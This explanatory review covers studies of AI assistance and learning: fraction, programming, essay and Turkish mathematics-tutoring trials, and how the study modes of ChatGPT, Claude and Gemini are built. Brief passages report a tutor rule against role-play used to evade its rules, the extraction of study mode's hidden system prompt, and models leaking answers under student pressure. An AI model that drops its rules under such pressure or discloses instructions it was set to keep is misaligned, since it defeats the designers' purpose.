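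The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points or 0.74 SD, although both the paper and Anthropic's summary for general readers, *AI assistance coding skills*, give the gap as 17 percentage points. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on its fellowship programme. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so the result does not suit its commercial interests.

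Programmers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which was not statistically significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with the AI completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to spot them. Losing this skill is a problem because people need it to check code that an AI has written.

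Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Seven programmers asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65 percent on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI, and took 22 minutes. Four programmers had the AI write everything. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39 percent. Another four, who began with a question or two and gradually handed the rest of the work to the AI, averaged 35 percent.

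People who asked the assistant more questions didn't necessarily learn more. Four people who repeatedly asked it to check or repair their code had the lowest average score, 24 percent, and took the longest, 31 minutes. Three who asked for explanations along with their code averaged 68 percent. Two who had the AI write the code first and then asked it how the code worked had the highest average, 86 percent. Two people are far too few to recommend the method, but their scores suggest that people can still learn after seeing an answer if they then try to understand it.

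As with the hints, these programmers chose how to use the AI, and Anthropic states that the analysis doesn't show that any one way causes better learning than another. People who already understand programming better may find it easier to ask about concepts.

In the first early trial run, about 35 percent of participants used AI when they were supposed to work without it. In the second, about 25 percent still did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside AI but don't mention screen recordings. Hidden AI use could have raised test scores in their comparison group, while hidden use in the chatbot group would have made the measured harm too small.

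*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) compared each participant's performance on two programs. The 35 participants each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, then searched both for errors the researchers had planted. On average, they took 20 percent less time with the code they had written themselves and found 11 percent more of the errors. Only 36 percent reported understanding their own code better than the generated code, so many may not have noticed a difference.

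AI help doesn't always leave people worse off. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with an AI assistant finished a round with about 27 of 64 discs, compared with 22 for people without one. In later rounds without the AI, they had no reliable advantage but rated their own success higher. Those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it.

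### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most widely debated experiment on AI and thinking, and one of the least conclusive. Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used electroencephalography (EEG) to record 54 people's brain activity through the scalp while they wrote essays. Groups of 18 used ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Only 18 people took part in a final session, in which those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. The differences didn't fully disappear.

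Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a reliable test would have needed about 159 people. They also note that the preprint allows for up to 1,000 separate statistical analyses without clearly explaining how it guards against chance findings. The preprint also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the final session.

The brain recordings are hard to interpret. Weaker connectivity might mean less thinking, but Stanković and colleagues note that it could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. ChatGPT users' trouble quoting their essays is easier to explain, since people are likely to remember less of what they didn't write. Neither finding shows that the users became worse at writing essays by themselves.

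### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), the Middlebury College study that Entrepreneur reported, tested what students could write a week later. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. Every student received a short introductory text. A random half could also use AI, with a ChatGPT account already open, while the others had ordinary search and reference sites.

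Students who had had access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the comparison group on a five-question test taken without AI immediately afterwards. The comparison group averaged 56.3 percent, and the difference was 0.27 SD, or about a third of one question. On a ten-question test a week later, the students who had had AI were still ahead by 5.1 points, which was again 0.27 SD, or about half a question.

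These are intention-to-treat effects, and only about two-thirds of the students allowed to use AI used the ChatGPT account. Contractor and Reyes estimate an effect of about 0.40 SD for students who used AI because they had permission.

Some students cheated by getting help during the first test, and this was more common in the AI group. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could explain at most about a third of the immediate gain. It can't readily explain the gain a week later, when students sat a different test.

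AI changed the quality of the essays very little while students had access to it. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, the students who had been given AI wrote more clearly (0.30 SD) and kept closer to the question (0.26 SD). Their overall quality was 0.20 SD higher, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Access to AI didn't produce the drop in unaided performance that the fraction trials would have suggested.

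Contractor and Reyes also used the chat logs to classify how students used the AI. About half of the AI users worked with it, usually by asking it to explain things, and a third had it do the work.

Students who had the AI do the work handed in essays that were 0.54 SD better than the comparison group's that day, but they wrote no better than that group a week later. Their advantage on the knowledge test also shrank, from 0.33 SD to 0.19 SD. Students who asked for explanations saw their test advantage fall from 0.44 SD to 0.29 SD. Their unaided essays were 0.22 SD better, although that estimate was imprecise.

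The pattern resembles the split between answers and hints, and it has the same weakness, because both studies randomized who could use AI but not how they used it. The groups were also small, at roughly 35 and 23 students. Still, the students who let AI do the work were, if anything, slightly ahead of the comparison group a week later, whereas the adults who took answers in the fraction trial were clearly behind theirs within minutes.

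### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation is that the AI took over different parts of the work. The fraction test measured the skill that people had handed over to the AI. Someone who copies 5/16 from a chatbot doesn't practise subtracting fractions, and can't learn how from the answer alone.

The Middlebury tests measured knowledge of a topic, which students could gain by reading a chatbot's explanation, or even a paragraph on carbon capture that they had ChatGPT draft. Programming with Trio also requires learning new concepts, but it takes practice at fixing errors as well. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly suggests that the outcome depends on how people and AI divide the thinking rather than on the technology itself.

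Essay writing doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. It is a skill, and the students with AI spent less time practising it, yet they wrote no worse a week later. Perhaps one session makes little difference to undergraduates who have written essays for years. Adults who haven't added fractions since school may learn more from twelve problems, and so lose more by skipping the practice.

The experiments also differed in their incentives. Middlebury students earned a ticket in a $100 prize draw for each correct test answer, so they had a reason to learn. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount regardless of how well they did. Shen and Tamkin also paid a flat fee and told programmers to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged some to let the AI write the code.

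The Middlebury students were also strong students, with an average grade of about 3.7 out of 4. Those in the lowest quarter by grades or by scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, gained only about 0.05 SD from access to AI. The other quarters mostly gained several times as much, though these estimates are rough. This fits Pea's worry that the learners who most need support are poorly equipped to choose it.

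Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 13 other randomised experiments, none of them by Liu and colleagues or Shen and Tamkin. Across all these, access to AI raised unaided performance by 0.18 SD on average, but the results ranged from clear losses to large gains. The losses often came where AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains where it acted more like a coach. The experiments also differed in subject, length and participants, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

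The amount of time students spend studying may matter as much as any of this. The Middlebury students spent about 33 minutes on the task with or without AI, but those with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. A student at home who finishes an essay early can stop working instead. As Contractor and Reyes point out, their result is about learning per unit of time, so AI could help students learn more per minute and still leave them knowing less by the end of term if they spend less time studying.

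## The Turkish school trial that compared an answering chatbot with a hinting one

In the fraction and programming experiments, people chose whether to ask for hints or answers, so motivation may explain why those who asked for hints did better. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) removed that choice in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They gave some high-school classes a chatbot that gave answers, some a chatbot that gave hints and some no AI, then tested everyone without help.

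Nearly 1,000 students at one large high school in Turkey took part in the autumn of 2023. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, a now old model that was unreliable at the mathematics these students were doing.

### A lesson in three parts

The trial included about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions over the semester, on topics it had already studied, such as probability, functions and the equations of lines. Together the sessions covered about 15 percent of the mathematics curriculum.

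The teacher began each session by reviewing the topic and solving an example or two on the board. Students then worked through four or five practice problems, which was the only part of the session where the groups differed. The control group had notes and textbooks but no devices. The other two groups also had laptops, which opened directly onto one of the chatbots. Everyone then put the books and laptops away and took an exam alone.

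The teachers who wrote the exams paired each exam problem with a similar practice problem. In one session, 11th-grade students practised finding the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. On the exam, they had to find the line through (1, −2) that is perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. Both problems require finding the slope of one line and using it to write the equation of another, but remembering the first answer doesn't help with the second.

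Scores on the practice problems and the exam both counted towards students' grades. This gave students a reason to take the exam seriously, but it also rewarded them for copying answers during practice, as graded homework does.

The school places students in classes at random, except in honours classes, which the main analysis excludes. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to the three groups, using a program that balanced the groups and accounted for the limited supply of laptops. The main analysis covers 839 students: 320 in the control group, 242 with the answering chatbot and 277 with the hinting one. Independent graders marked the papers, so teachers' expectations of students couldn't affect the scores.

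Five class sessions went ahead without the planned chatbot, for reasons such as laptops arriving late. The team still counted those students in their assigned groups, and leaving them out barely changes the results. Absence rates were similar across the groups.

### What went into GPT Tutor

The team called the answering chatbot GPT Base and the hinting one GPT Tutor. The two chatbots looked the same to students and differed only in their system instructions, which students couldn't see. The 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes an example of each one's instructions.

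The instructions for GPT Base were very short. They included the problem and told GPT-4 to tutor the student through it, but also to follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer would usually get it.

The instructions for GPT Tutor told GPT-4 never to give the full solution. It had to ask for the student's work so far and a description of where they were stuck, and could not help until it had both. Then it could point out a mistake or give a hint, starting with as little information as possible and adding more if the student still struggled. It could confirm a correct answer, but had to ask for an explanation if the student had reached that answer without guidance. It also had to ignore requests to role-play, a common way of getting a chatbot to drop its rules.

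For every practice problem, teachers at the school wrote one or more correct solutions, a list of likely mistakes and advice on how to respond to each. In the parallel-line problem, a student might say that the slope of 2x − 3y + 5 = 0 is 2, because 2 is the number in front of x, when the slope is actually 2/3. The teachers anticipated this mistake and instructed GPT-4 to warn the student that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope. If a student hadn't started, GPT-4 was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

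This fits Pea's account of scaffolding in one respect, since the help depended on what the student had managed so far. But the printed instructions include nothing about withdrawing help from one session to the next, so they lack the fading he considered essential.

The instructions could have been better. The printed example prompt for GPT-4 describes the student as learning about conditional propositions, a topic in logic, but then presents the geometry problem. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering" (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026).

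### Higher practice scores and lower exam scores

The table gives scores out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus the difference Bastani and colleagues estimated after adjusting for students' earlier grades, their teacher, the grader and other factors.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

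During practice, GPT Base raised scores by 13.7 points (48 percent) and GPT Tutor raised them by 36.1 points (127 percent). On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points (17 percent) lower than the control group. Students who had used GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 17 percent fall is a drop of 5.4 points, because the exams were hard and the control group earned only about a third of the marks. Each exam had about four problems, so the loss is roughly a fifth of one problem. Contractor and Reyes convert it to an effect of −0.19 SD, close to what Liu and colleagues found in their second fraction trial.

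The standard errors imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the GPT Base loss of about 1 to 10 points, so the harm is fairly well established but its size is uncertain. The team's preregistered analysis, a simple comparison of average scores, gave a smaller loss of 3.5 points, or about 11 percent. Other versions, such as one that included the honours classes and one that included students who had skipped the survey, gave losses of 4 to 7 points.

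For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points below the control group to 2 points above it. A gain of 2 points would be about 0.08 SD, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. The hinting design avoided most of the harm caused by the answering design but produced no clear gain over having no AI.

The lack of a gain on the exam is surprising because students with GPT Tutor had scored more than twice as high as the control group on the practice problems. The teachers who supplied the hints knew what the exam would cover. Özge Kabakcı, a co-author who once chaired the school's mathematics department, led the writing of the practice problems and the exams. These conditions should have given well-aimed hints a good chance of raising exam scores.

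Soderstrom and Bjork's distinction between performance and learning explains how this can happen. A well-timed hint helps a student finish the current problem, but the student may still not know what to do without one. Students in the control group got less done but had to find each step themselves, so they may have learned about as much as the students who got hints.

Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice, but neither detectably changed the gap in the exam. A school that judged the chatbots by practice scores would have concluded that both helped everyone, especially weaker students.

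### What students typed

The chat logs help explain the harm. Students using GPT Base most often opened by asking for the answer, with messages such as "what is the answer", or by copying in the question, which the chatbot already had. These two kinds of message made up 67 percent of students' first messages about a problem in the first session and 62 percent in the fourth. Requests for help in solving the problem never exceeded 15 percent.

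Students with GPT Tutor behaved differently, and the difference grew over time. In the first session, 31 percent of their first messages repeated the question. By the fourth, that had fallen to 13 percent, and the most common first message was the student's own attempt at an answer, at 24 percent. Another 22 percent asked for help working out how to solve the problem. Students also sent more messages per problem than those with GPT Base, and spent about two minutes longer with the chatbot per session, on top of an average of 15.5 minutes.

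Because the classes were assigned at random, the chatbot's design probably caused this change in behaviour. Students soon stop asking for answers when the chatbot doesn't give them. This is encouraging for assistants that ask questions, because students don't need unusual motivation to use one as intended, at least in a classroom where nothing else is available.

Students may have done less thinking than the logs suggest, though. Bastani and colleagues count every attempted answer as substantive, including messages like "is f(0) = 6". GPT Tutor would confirm a correct answer, so a student could send a guess to find out whether it was right. Many of the requests for help were also the same stock sentence, which takes no more thought to send than a request for the answer.

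### What students thought they had learned

After each exam, students said how much they thought they had learned and how well they had done. Those with GPT Base did worse than the control group but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group but thought they had done better, and they rated the practice period as more useful preparation for the exam.

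The survey then asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have the chatbot's help. Students with GPT Base offered about two minutes more than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor offered nearly four minutes more than the control group.

Students misjudged how much they were learning with both designs, as people did in the keystroke experiment that Bjork and Bjork describe, so students' satisfaction is poor evidence that a tutoring tool works. GPT Tutor may have protected students' learning, but it didn't make them better judges of it, and independent judgment depends partly on recognizing gaps in one's knowledge.

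### Hints or correct information

Besides having a different teaching style, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, while GPT Base had to work them out. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time. It used the wrong method in 42 percent of its replies and made arithmetic errors with the right method in 8 percent.

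Students with GPT Base may therefore have done worse on the exam because they copied answers instead of practising, or because a chatbot that was wrong half the time taught them bad methods. Only the first explanation supports the case for hints, since a more accurate chatbot could avoid the second problem.

During practice, GPT Tutor's users outscored the control group by 127 percent and GPT Base's users by 48 percent. This gap arose mostly because students copied wrong answers from GPT Base and lost marks. Bastani and colleagues estimated how each group's scores varied with GPT Base's error rate on a problem. On problems that GPT Base always got right, its users scored about 36 points above the control group, and GPT Tutor's users scored about 34 points above it. The gap therefore isn't evidence that hints work better than answers.

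Bastani and colleagues argue that the chatbot's wrong methods weren't the main reason students with GPT Base scored lower on the exam. If they had been, these students should have done especially badly on exam problems when the chatbot had used a wrong method on the practice version. The team found no significant sign of this, but the estimate is imprecise. Its confidence interval includes an extra loss of up to 11 points on those problems, so wrong methods could still have contributed.

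The effects of the chatbot's mistakes also suggest that students were copying its answers. High-school students know arithmetic fairly well, so if they had been reading the chatbot's working, they should have caught more of its arithmetic errors than its errors of method. But both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. Some students, however, may have read the working and trusted a computer to add correctly.

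Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the exam estimates for problems that GPT Base always solved correctly are perhaps the most useful for judging them. On these problems, students who had used GPT Base scored about 3.5 points below the control group, and students who had used GPT Tutor scored about 3 points above it. Neither difference is statistically significant. Still, a gap between the two groups remains when both chatbots have the right answer, which suggests that accuracy isn't the whole explanation.

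Liu and colleagues' fraction trials also suggest that copying answers can lower people's unaided performance even when the answers are correct. Their chatbot had every correct solution, and its users still did worse afterwards.

Even if accuracy isn't the explanation, the teachers' notes might be. Only GPT Tutor had these notes, which described the mistakes to expect on each problem. To separate the effect of hinting from that of the notes, researchers would need to test an answering chatbot and a hinting chatbot, each with and without the notes. Bastani and colleagues tested only the answering chatbot without the notes and the hinting chatbot with them.

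The trial did not test an answering chatbot with the teachers' solutions, which would show how much harm answers do when they are correct and well explained. Such a chatbot might do less harm than GPT Base, because students could learn from a good explanation, or more, because copying would always give them the right answer. The trial also did not test a hinting chatbot without the teachers' notes. That would be closer to what students have at home, where they bring their own problems and no teacher has told the chatbot which mistakes students usually make. It could easily have done worse than GPT Tutor, since a model that can't solve a problem will probably give poor hints about it.

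### One school and one semester

The students were fairly privileged. About 77 percent of those in the main analysis had two parents with college degrees, and 62 percent had private tutoring. Students whose tutors can explain what they missed may lose less by copying answers and gain less from a chatbot's hints. The researchers found little sign that the effects on exam scores differed between students with and without private tutors, or between those with higher and lower grades. These results don't show what would happen in a school where hardly anyone has a tutor.

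The trial also covered only mathematics, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right. Dolan notes that the results may differ in subjects such as writing, which lack such clear standards. GPT Tutor was reliable largely because it had been given the correct solutions, which a history teacher can't supply for an essay question.

A more serious limitation is that students took each exam straight after practising, and nobody tested what they remembered a week or a month later. This could hide a benefit of hints, because the advantages of effortful practice may appear only later, as they did in Rohrer and Taylor's experiment with the volumes of solids. GPT Tutor's users may have kept more of what they learned, but the control group worked even harder during practice and may have kept more still.

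The trial also can't show what happens when students use such tools every day. Its four sessions covered 15 percent of a semester's mathematics, which is more realistic than a single session with strangers online but still a small part of a student's schooling. Losses might accumulate as each topic builds on the last, or students might stop copying after a few bad exam results. The survey makes the second possibility less likely, since students with GPT Base didn't notice that they had done worse.

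Sungu said he hadn't expected AI to harm learning. The researchers warn against concluding from GPT Tutor's results that well-designed AI can't improve learning. That seems right, because the trial tested only one set of instructions on one model. A better tutor might produce a gain that this one didn't, but the trial offers no direct evidence of that.

### Later trials with similar comparisons

Several later trials have made similar comparisons with older students in other subjects. Contractor and Reyes summarise three that compared ordinary chatbot use, guided use and no AI. At the Technical University of Munich, Bassner and others gave programming students a 90-minute exercise with ChatGPT, an AI tutor that offered step-by-step support, or no AI. On an unaided test of knowledge, both AI groups had learned about as much as the group without AI.

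At the University of Nottingham, Franco and others had 572 students learn some Esperanto. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT did about as well on an unaided exam as students without it, whether or not they also received written advice on using it to learn. In a smaller trial by Hou and others, 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering. Those who used an AI with a structured set of prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with lecture slides alone, while those who used the same AI without guidance gained almost nothing.

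Bastani and colleagues found clear harm from an ordinary chatbot, but none of these three trials did, and only Hou and others found a clear benefit from guidance. The guidance also took very different forms, since students given written advice could still ask for the answer, whereas GPT Tutor withheld it. The three trials differ too much from the Turkish one to count as repeats of it with a newer model.

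*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a newer model built for teaching, in British mathematics classes. Students got help from LearnLM supervised by human tutors, from human tutors alone, or from hints written in advance. No group had a chatbot that simply gave answers, so the trial can't show whether the gap between GPT Base and GPT Tutor would persist with better models.

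Students in the Turkish trial also could not bypass the hints. The laptops showed only the assigned chatbot, and a teacher and another staff member watched to make sure nobody opened anything else. At home, a student who gets a hint instead of an answer can paste the problem into an ordinary chatbot, so the same design may protect learning much less.

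## How the study and learning modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work

The hinting chatbot in the Turkish trial had a teacher's solution to every problem, and staff watched to make sure students used nothing else. The modes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in 2025 must work on any problem a user brings, without a teacher's solutions or supervision, and the user can usually switch the mode off with a click or two.

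### Three launches

Claude's learning mode was the first of the three, announced on 2 April 2025 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* as part of a version of Claude for universities. Students used it inside Projects, which are saved conversations they can organise around an assignment or topic. In August, Anthropic opened it to everyone as a "Learning" option in the menu that sets Claude's style of reply. Drew Bent, the company's education lead, told Engadget that the idea came from conversations with university students, who kept bringing up "brain rot" (*Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*).

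By then, both rivals had modes of their own. OpenAI launched study mode, aimed mainly at college students, for free and paying users on 29 July. Google followed on 6 August with Guided Learning, and gave teachers a link they could post for a class.

### What users get instead of the answer

According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude might respond to a request for a solution with "How would you approach this problem?" or ask what evidence supports a student's conclusion. In a calculus example from Northeastern University's *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study*, a student asks how to solve a problem and Claude asks what happens to the function as x approaches a certain value. This reply gives the student a hint that the problem is about a limit.

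ChatGPT's study mode mixes questions and hints with a lot of explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes short sections of information, quizzes, and questions that establish the user's level. Gemini's Guided Learning is similar but uses more pictures and video. Heymans's *Guided Learning in Gemini* (2025) compares how Gemini responds to the same physics homework problem with and without the mode. Ordinary Gemini gives the information immediately, while Guided Learning starts by breaking the problem into steps.

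Why Try AI's *I Tested Three Different AI "Study" Modes* tested them with an extreme case, the question "What is 2+2?" ChatGPT immediately tried to help the user picture the sum, while Claude first tried to find out who was asking and why. Claude's reply would irritate most adults but would be sensible for a six-year-old, and Claude can't tell from the question alone which of them is asking.

### Study mode's instructions

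At launch, study mode was an ordinary ChatGPT model with extra system instructions, which OpenAI wrote with teachers, scientists and education experts. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print these instructions on launch day. He tried a few approaches and got the same text each time, so it is probably genuine.

OpenAI instructed the model to find out the user's goals and school level, and to aim its explanations at a 10th-grade student (aged about 15) if the user doesn't say. It should build on what the user knows, use questions and small steps, and check after a hard part that the user can restate the idea. The most emphatic instruction, in capitals, is "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM." The model should also be brief and never send essay-length replies.

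These are general rules about teaching, whereas much of GPT Tutor's prompt was about the specific problem the student was working on. If a user says that (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 equals 5/6, study mode has to work out the mistake from the wrong answer alone.

Models were decent but not excellent at noticing students' mistakes in 2025, and a tutor that misses a mistake will ask about the wrong thing. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team, includes results on a set of mathematics tutoring problems from Khan Academy, an education charity. When a student's answer was wrong, the best two models judged it correctly about 80 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 66 percent of the time. Newer models probably do better.

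The main advantage of system instructions is that a company can quickly change how the assistant behaves in every new conversation by editing them, without retraining the model. OpenAI said it chose this method to learn quickly from students' feedback, even though it meant accepting "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations".

An early test showed that ChatGPT's study mode could behave differently depending on the model, even with the same instructions. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, Furze (2025) gave it an advanced mathematics problem using two of OpenAI's models. With o3, a reasoning model for paying subscribers, he got a short reply asking him to recall related topics. With GPT-4o, the default for free users, he got a worked answer much like the one he got with study mode off.

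Anthropic also built Claude's modes by changing the system instructions rather than training a separate model, as VentureBeat reported in August 2025.

OpenAI planned to train the behaviour directly into its main models once it knew what worked, but it is unclear whether it has done so. In October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT* listed the mode as available with every ChatGPT model and still warned that it might sometimes give a direct answer. The page did not explain how OpenAI now produces the behaviour. The warning does not rule out special training, because a model trained this way can also give direct answers.

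### How Google trained a model to teach

According to Heymans, who runs Google's learning products, the company found that better prompting alone couldn't produce a meaningful learning tool, so it developed LearnLM, a family of models with extra training for teaching. Google added LearnLM's capabilities to Gemini 2.5 a few months before it released Guided Learning.

Companies usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate example conversations. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the chatbot's replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The company then adjusts the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

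*LearnLM* (Google's LearnLM team, 2024) describes adding teaching material to every stage of training after the first. The team trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a developer or teacher provides, rather than to behave like one ideal tutor. After hearing from schools, education companies and others, the team had concluded that nobody could define an ideal tutor, because good tutoring varies too much with age, subject and culture.

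To do this, the team began each example conversation with a system instruction that described how the tutor taught in it. For the fraction problem, one instruction might require a single question at a time and forbid the final answer, so the tutor would ask which part to work out first. Another might call for a worked example followed by a similar exercise, so the tutor would show all the steps. The model learns from many such pairs to adapt its replies to the instruction.

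The instructions have to be specific. If every training conversation began with "be a good tutor", that sentence would not help the model predict what the tutor did next, so the model would learn to ignore it.

For the feedback stage, people rated replies on how well they followed the instruction. This worked significantly better than imitation alone. The team's explanation is that ratings capture the difference between following an instruction and nearly following it, which can be subtle, especially late in a long conversation.

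Google mixed this material with Gemini's ordinary training data instead of training on it separately at the end. A model that trains only on tutoring for a while can lose other skills, and it might start answering simple requests, such as one for a bus timetable, with a question. The mixed data ties the teaching behaviour to teaching instructions, so the model can respond as usual to everything else.

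LearnLM therefore relies on both methods, since it still needs a system instruction to start teaching and its training makes it more likely to follow that instruction. The drawback is that Google can't correct a flaw in the training as quickly as OpenAI can edit a sentence in its system instructions.

### What teachers thought of LearnLM

Google tested LearnLM by having teachers and other education experts play students. The team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a goal, a type of learner and an opening message. An expert played the same scenario with LearnLM and with a rival model, without knowing which was which. Each conversation lasted at least ten messages, and both models had the same system instructions. Different experts then judged the teaching from the transcripts, with about three reviewers for each pair of conversations. The test produced 2,360 conversations and over 10,000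 assessments. The paper gives two different counts for each group of experts (168 or 186 role-players, and 228 or 248 reviewers).

Reviewers preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31 percent, to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13 percent and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11 percent. These figures are the average strength of their preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons LearnLM won. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most useful because Google built LearnLM from that model. The gap therefore measures what the extra training added, which reviewers judged to be a real but not enormous improvement.

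The people who had played the students were less impressed. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and the other two. When they preferred LearnLM, they often said it had made them work for the answer or kept them on topic. One complained that it was "too reticent" when the student clearly needed help, and another found it a bit patronising.

LearnLM, which was trained to teach, also wrote more than the model it came from, with 174 words a reply compared with 130.

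The 2025 comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed the same split between students and reviewers. Expert reviewers preferred Gemini in 73 percent of match-ups, excluding ties. But the educators who had played the students rated Gemini and one version of GPT-4o equally good at helping them reach their goals. One educator wrote after talking with the OpenAI model that "as a lazy student" they would have loved it, but that it was no good as a tutor.

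Google designed both tests, chose the standards and came out ahead, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about the results. The experts judged whether the teaching looked good, and the LearnLM team acknowledges that it is unclear how well such judgments predict what students learn. Both tests also evaluated only the underlying models, not the three modes themselves.

### The modes side by side

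The table describes the modes as they stood when each became available to the general public.

| | Claude's learning mode | ChatGPT's study mode | Gemini's Guided Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to turn it on | Choose "Learning" in the style menu | Choose "Study and learn" in the tools menu | Choose it in the tools menu, or follow a teacher's link |
| How the company built it | System instructions | System instructions, with training planned for later | Training on teaching (LearnLM), probably with system instructions on top |
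| What it withholds | Immediate solutions | Answers to homework questions, and finished work generally | The immediate answer, though Google announced no rule against giving it |
| How to leave | Change the style at any time | Turn it off during the conversation | Return to an ordinary Gemini chat |

OpenAI has since let parents, and administrators at some universities, turn study mode on for other people.

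### Why models slip back into answering

In these modes, the system instructions tell the model to give hints, but most of its training rewarded a different kind of reply. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) points out that companies train chatbots on replies from people told to be as complete as possible in as few turns as possible. Tutoring calls for nearly the opposite, since a good reply may be deliberately incomplete and a good conversation may be long.

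The instructions for these modes are a page of text, while the model's habit of answering comes from a vast number of training examples. When a student types "just tell me", the request and the habit both make the model more likely to give the answer, and only the instructions make it less likely. The model will therefore probably not always follow the instructions.

Researchers call the result answer leakage. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of work on AI tutors, separates leakage caused by ordinary helpfulness from leakage caused by a student pressing for the answer. A tutor that resists one kind could still be prone to the other, so both need testing.

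A model can also leak an answer without stating it. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines leakage to include revealing the decisive calculation or narrowing the search so far that the learner no longer does the key step. Suppose a student is stuck on 7/8 − 1/2 and the tutor says, "Since a half is 4/8, what is 7/8 − 4/8?" This is a leak because the tutor converted the half, which was the hard part. The same reply would be fine if the tutor were supposed to be showing a worked example, because the definition depends on what the student is meant to be doing.

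The LearnLM team suggests another reason Socratic questioning is harder for an AI to use. It works partly because a student respects the teacher and feels some pressure to try. People tend to see a chatbot as a service, so they may be less willing to make an effort for one. This is a conjecture, but it fits the Turkish chat logs, where most students using the chatbot that gave answers asked for the answer straight away.

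### Tests of leakage and long explanations

Perczel and colleagues tested all three modes by hand, in dozens of conversations. A large audit was difficult in 2025 because the companies offered the modes only in their apps, not through the interfaces that let researchers send thousands of test messages automatically. They found that the modes gave away answers, wrote too much and relied on multiple-choice questions. When a student was confused, the modes tended to rephrase the problem instead of finding the cause.

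The three modes also behaved very much alike, even though Google had trained Gemini to teach and the other two companies relied on instructions. This casts some doubt on the idea that training solves the problem. But the test was informal, and two of the three researchers work for Polygence, a tutoring company that was developing its own model. The researchers' complaints are plausible but don't show how often each fault occurs.

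Perczel and colleagues have firmer numbers for ordinary models, which they paired with a simulated student. Human tutors on Polygence averaged 72 words per turn, while most of the models wrote 150 to 300. The models also asked three or four questions at once, compared with the humans' one or two, and left the student 5 to 15 percent of the conversation instead of nearly 30 percent. Part of the gap may arise because the human tutors were speaking on video calls, and people say less at a time than they write. A student can also skim a long written reply, but a student asked four questions at once will probably answer only the easiest.

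Polygence had already tried to fix this with instructions. In 2024 it built a tutor on GPT-4 and spent months refining the prompts, but the model still didn't reliably shorten its replies or vary its questions. The company then trained models on transcripts of its human tutors. With these models, simulated students did twice as much of the talking, and conversations lasted 50 percent longer. This is good evidence that training can change a model's conversational habits, but weaker evidence that it improves teaching, because the company was measuring how closely the models resembled the tutors whose transcripts they had been trained on.

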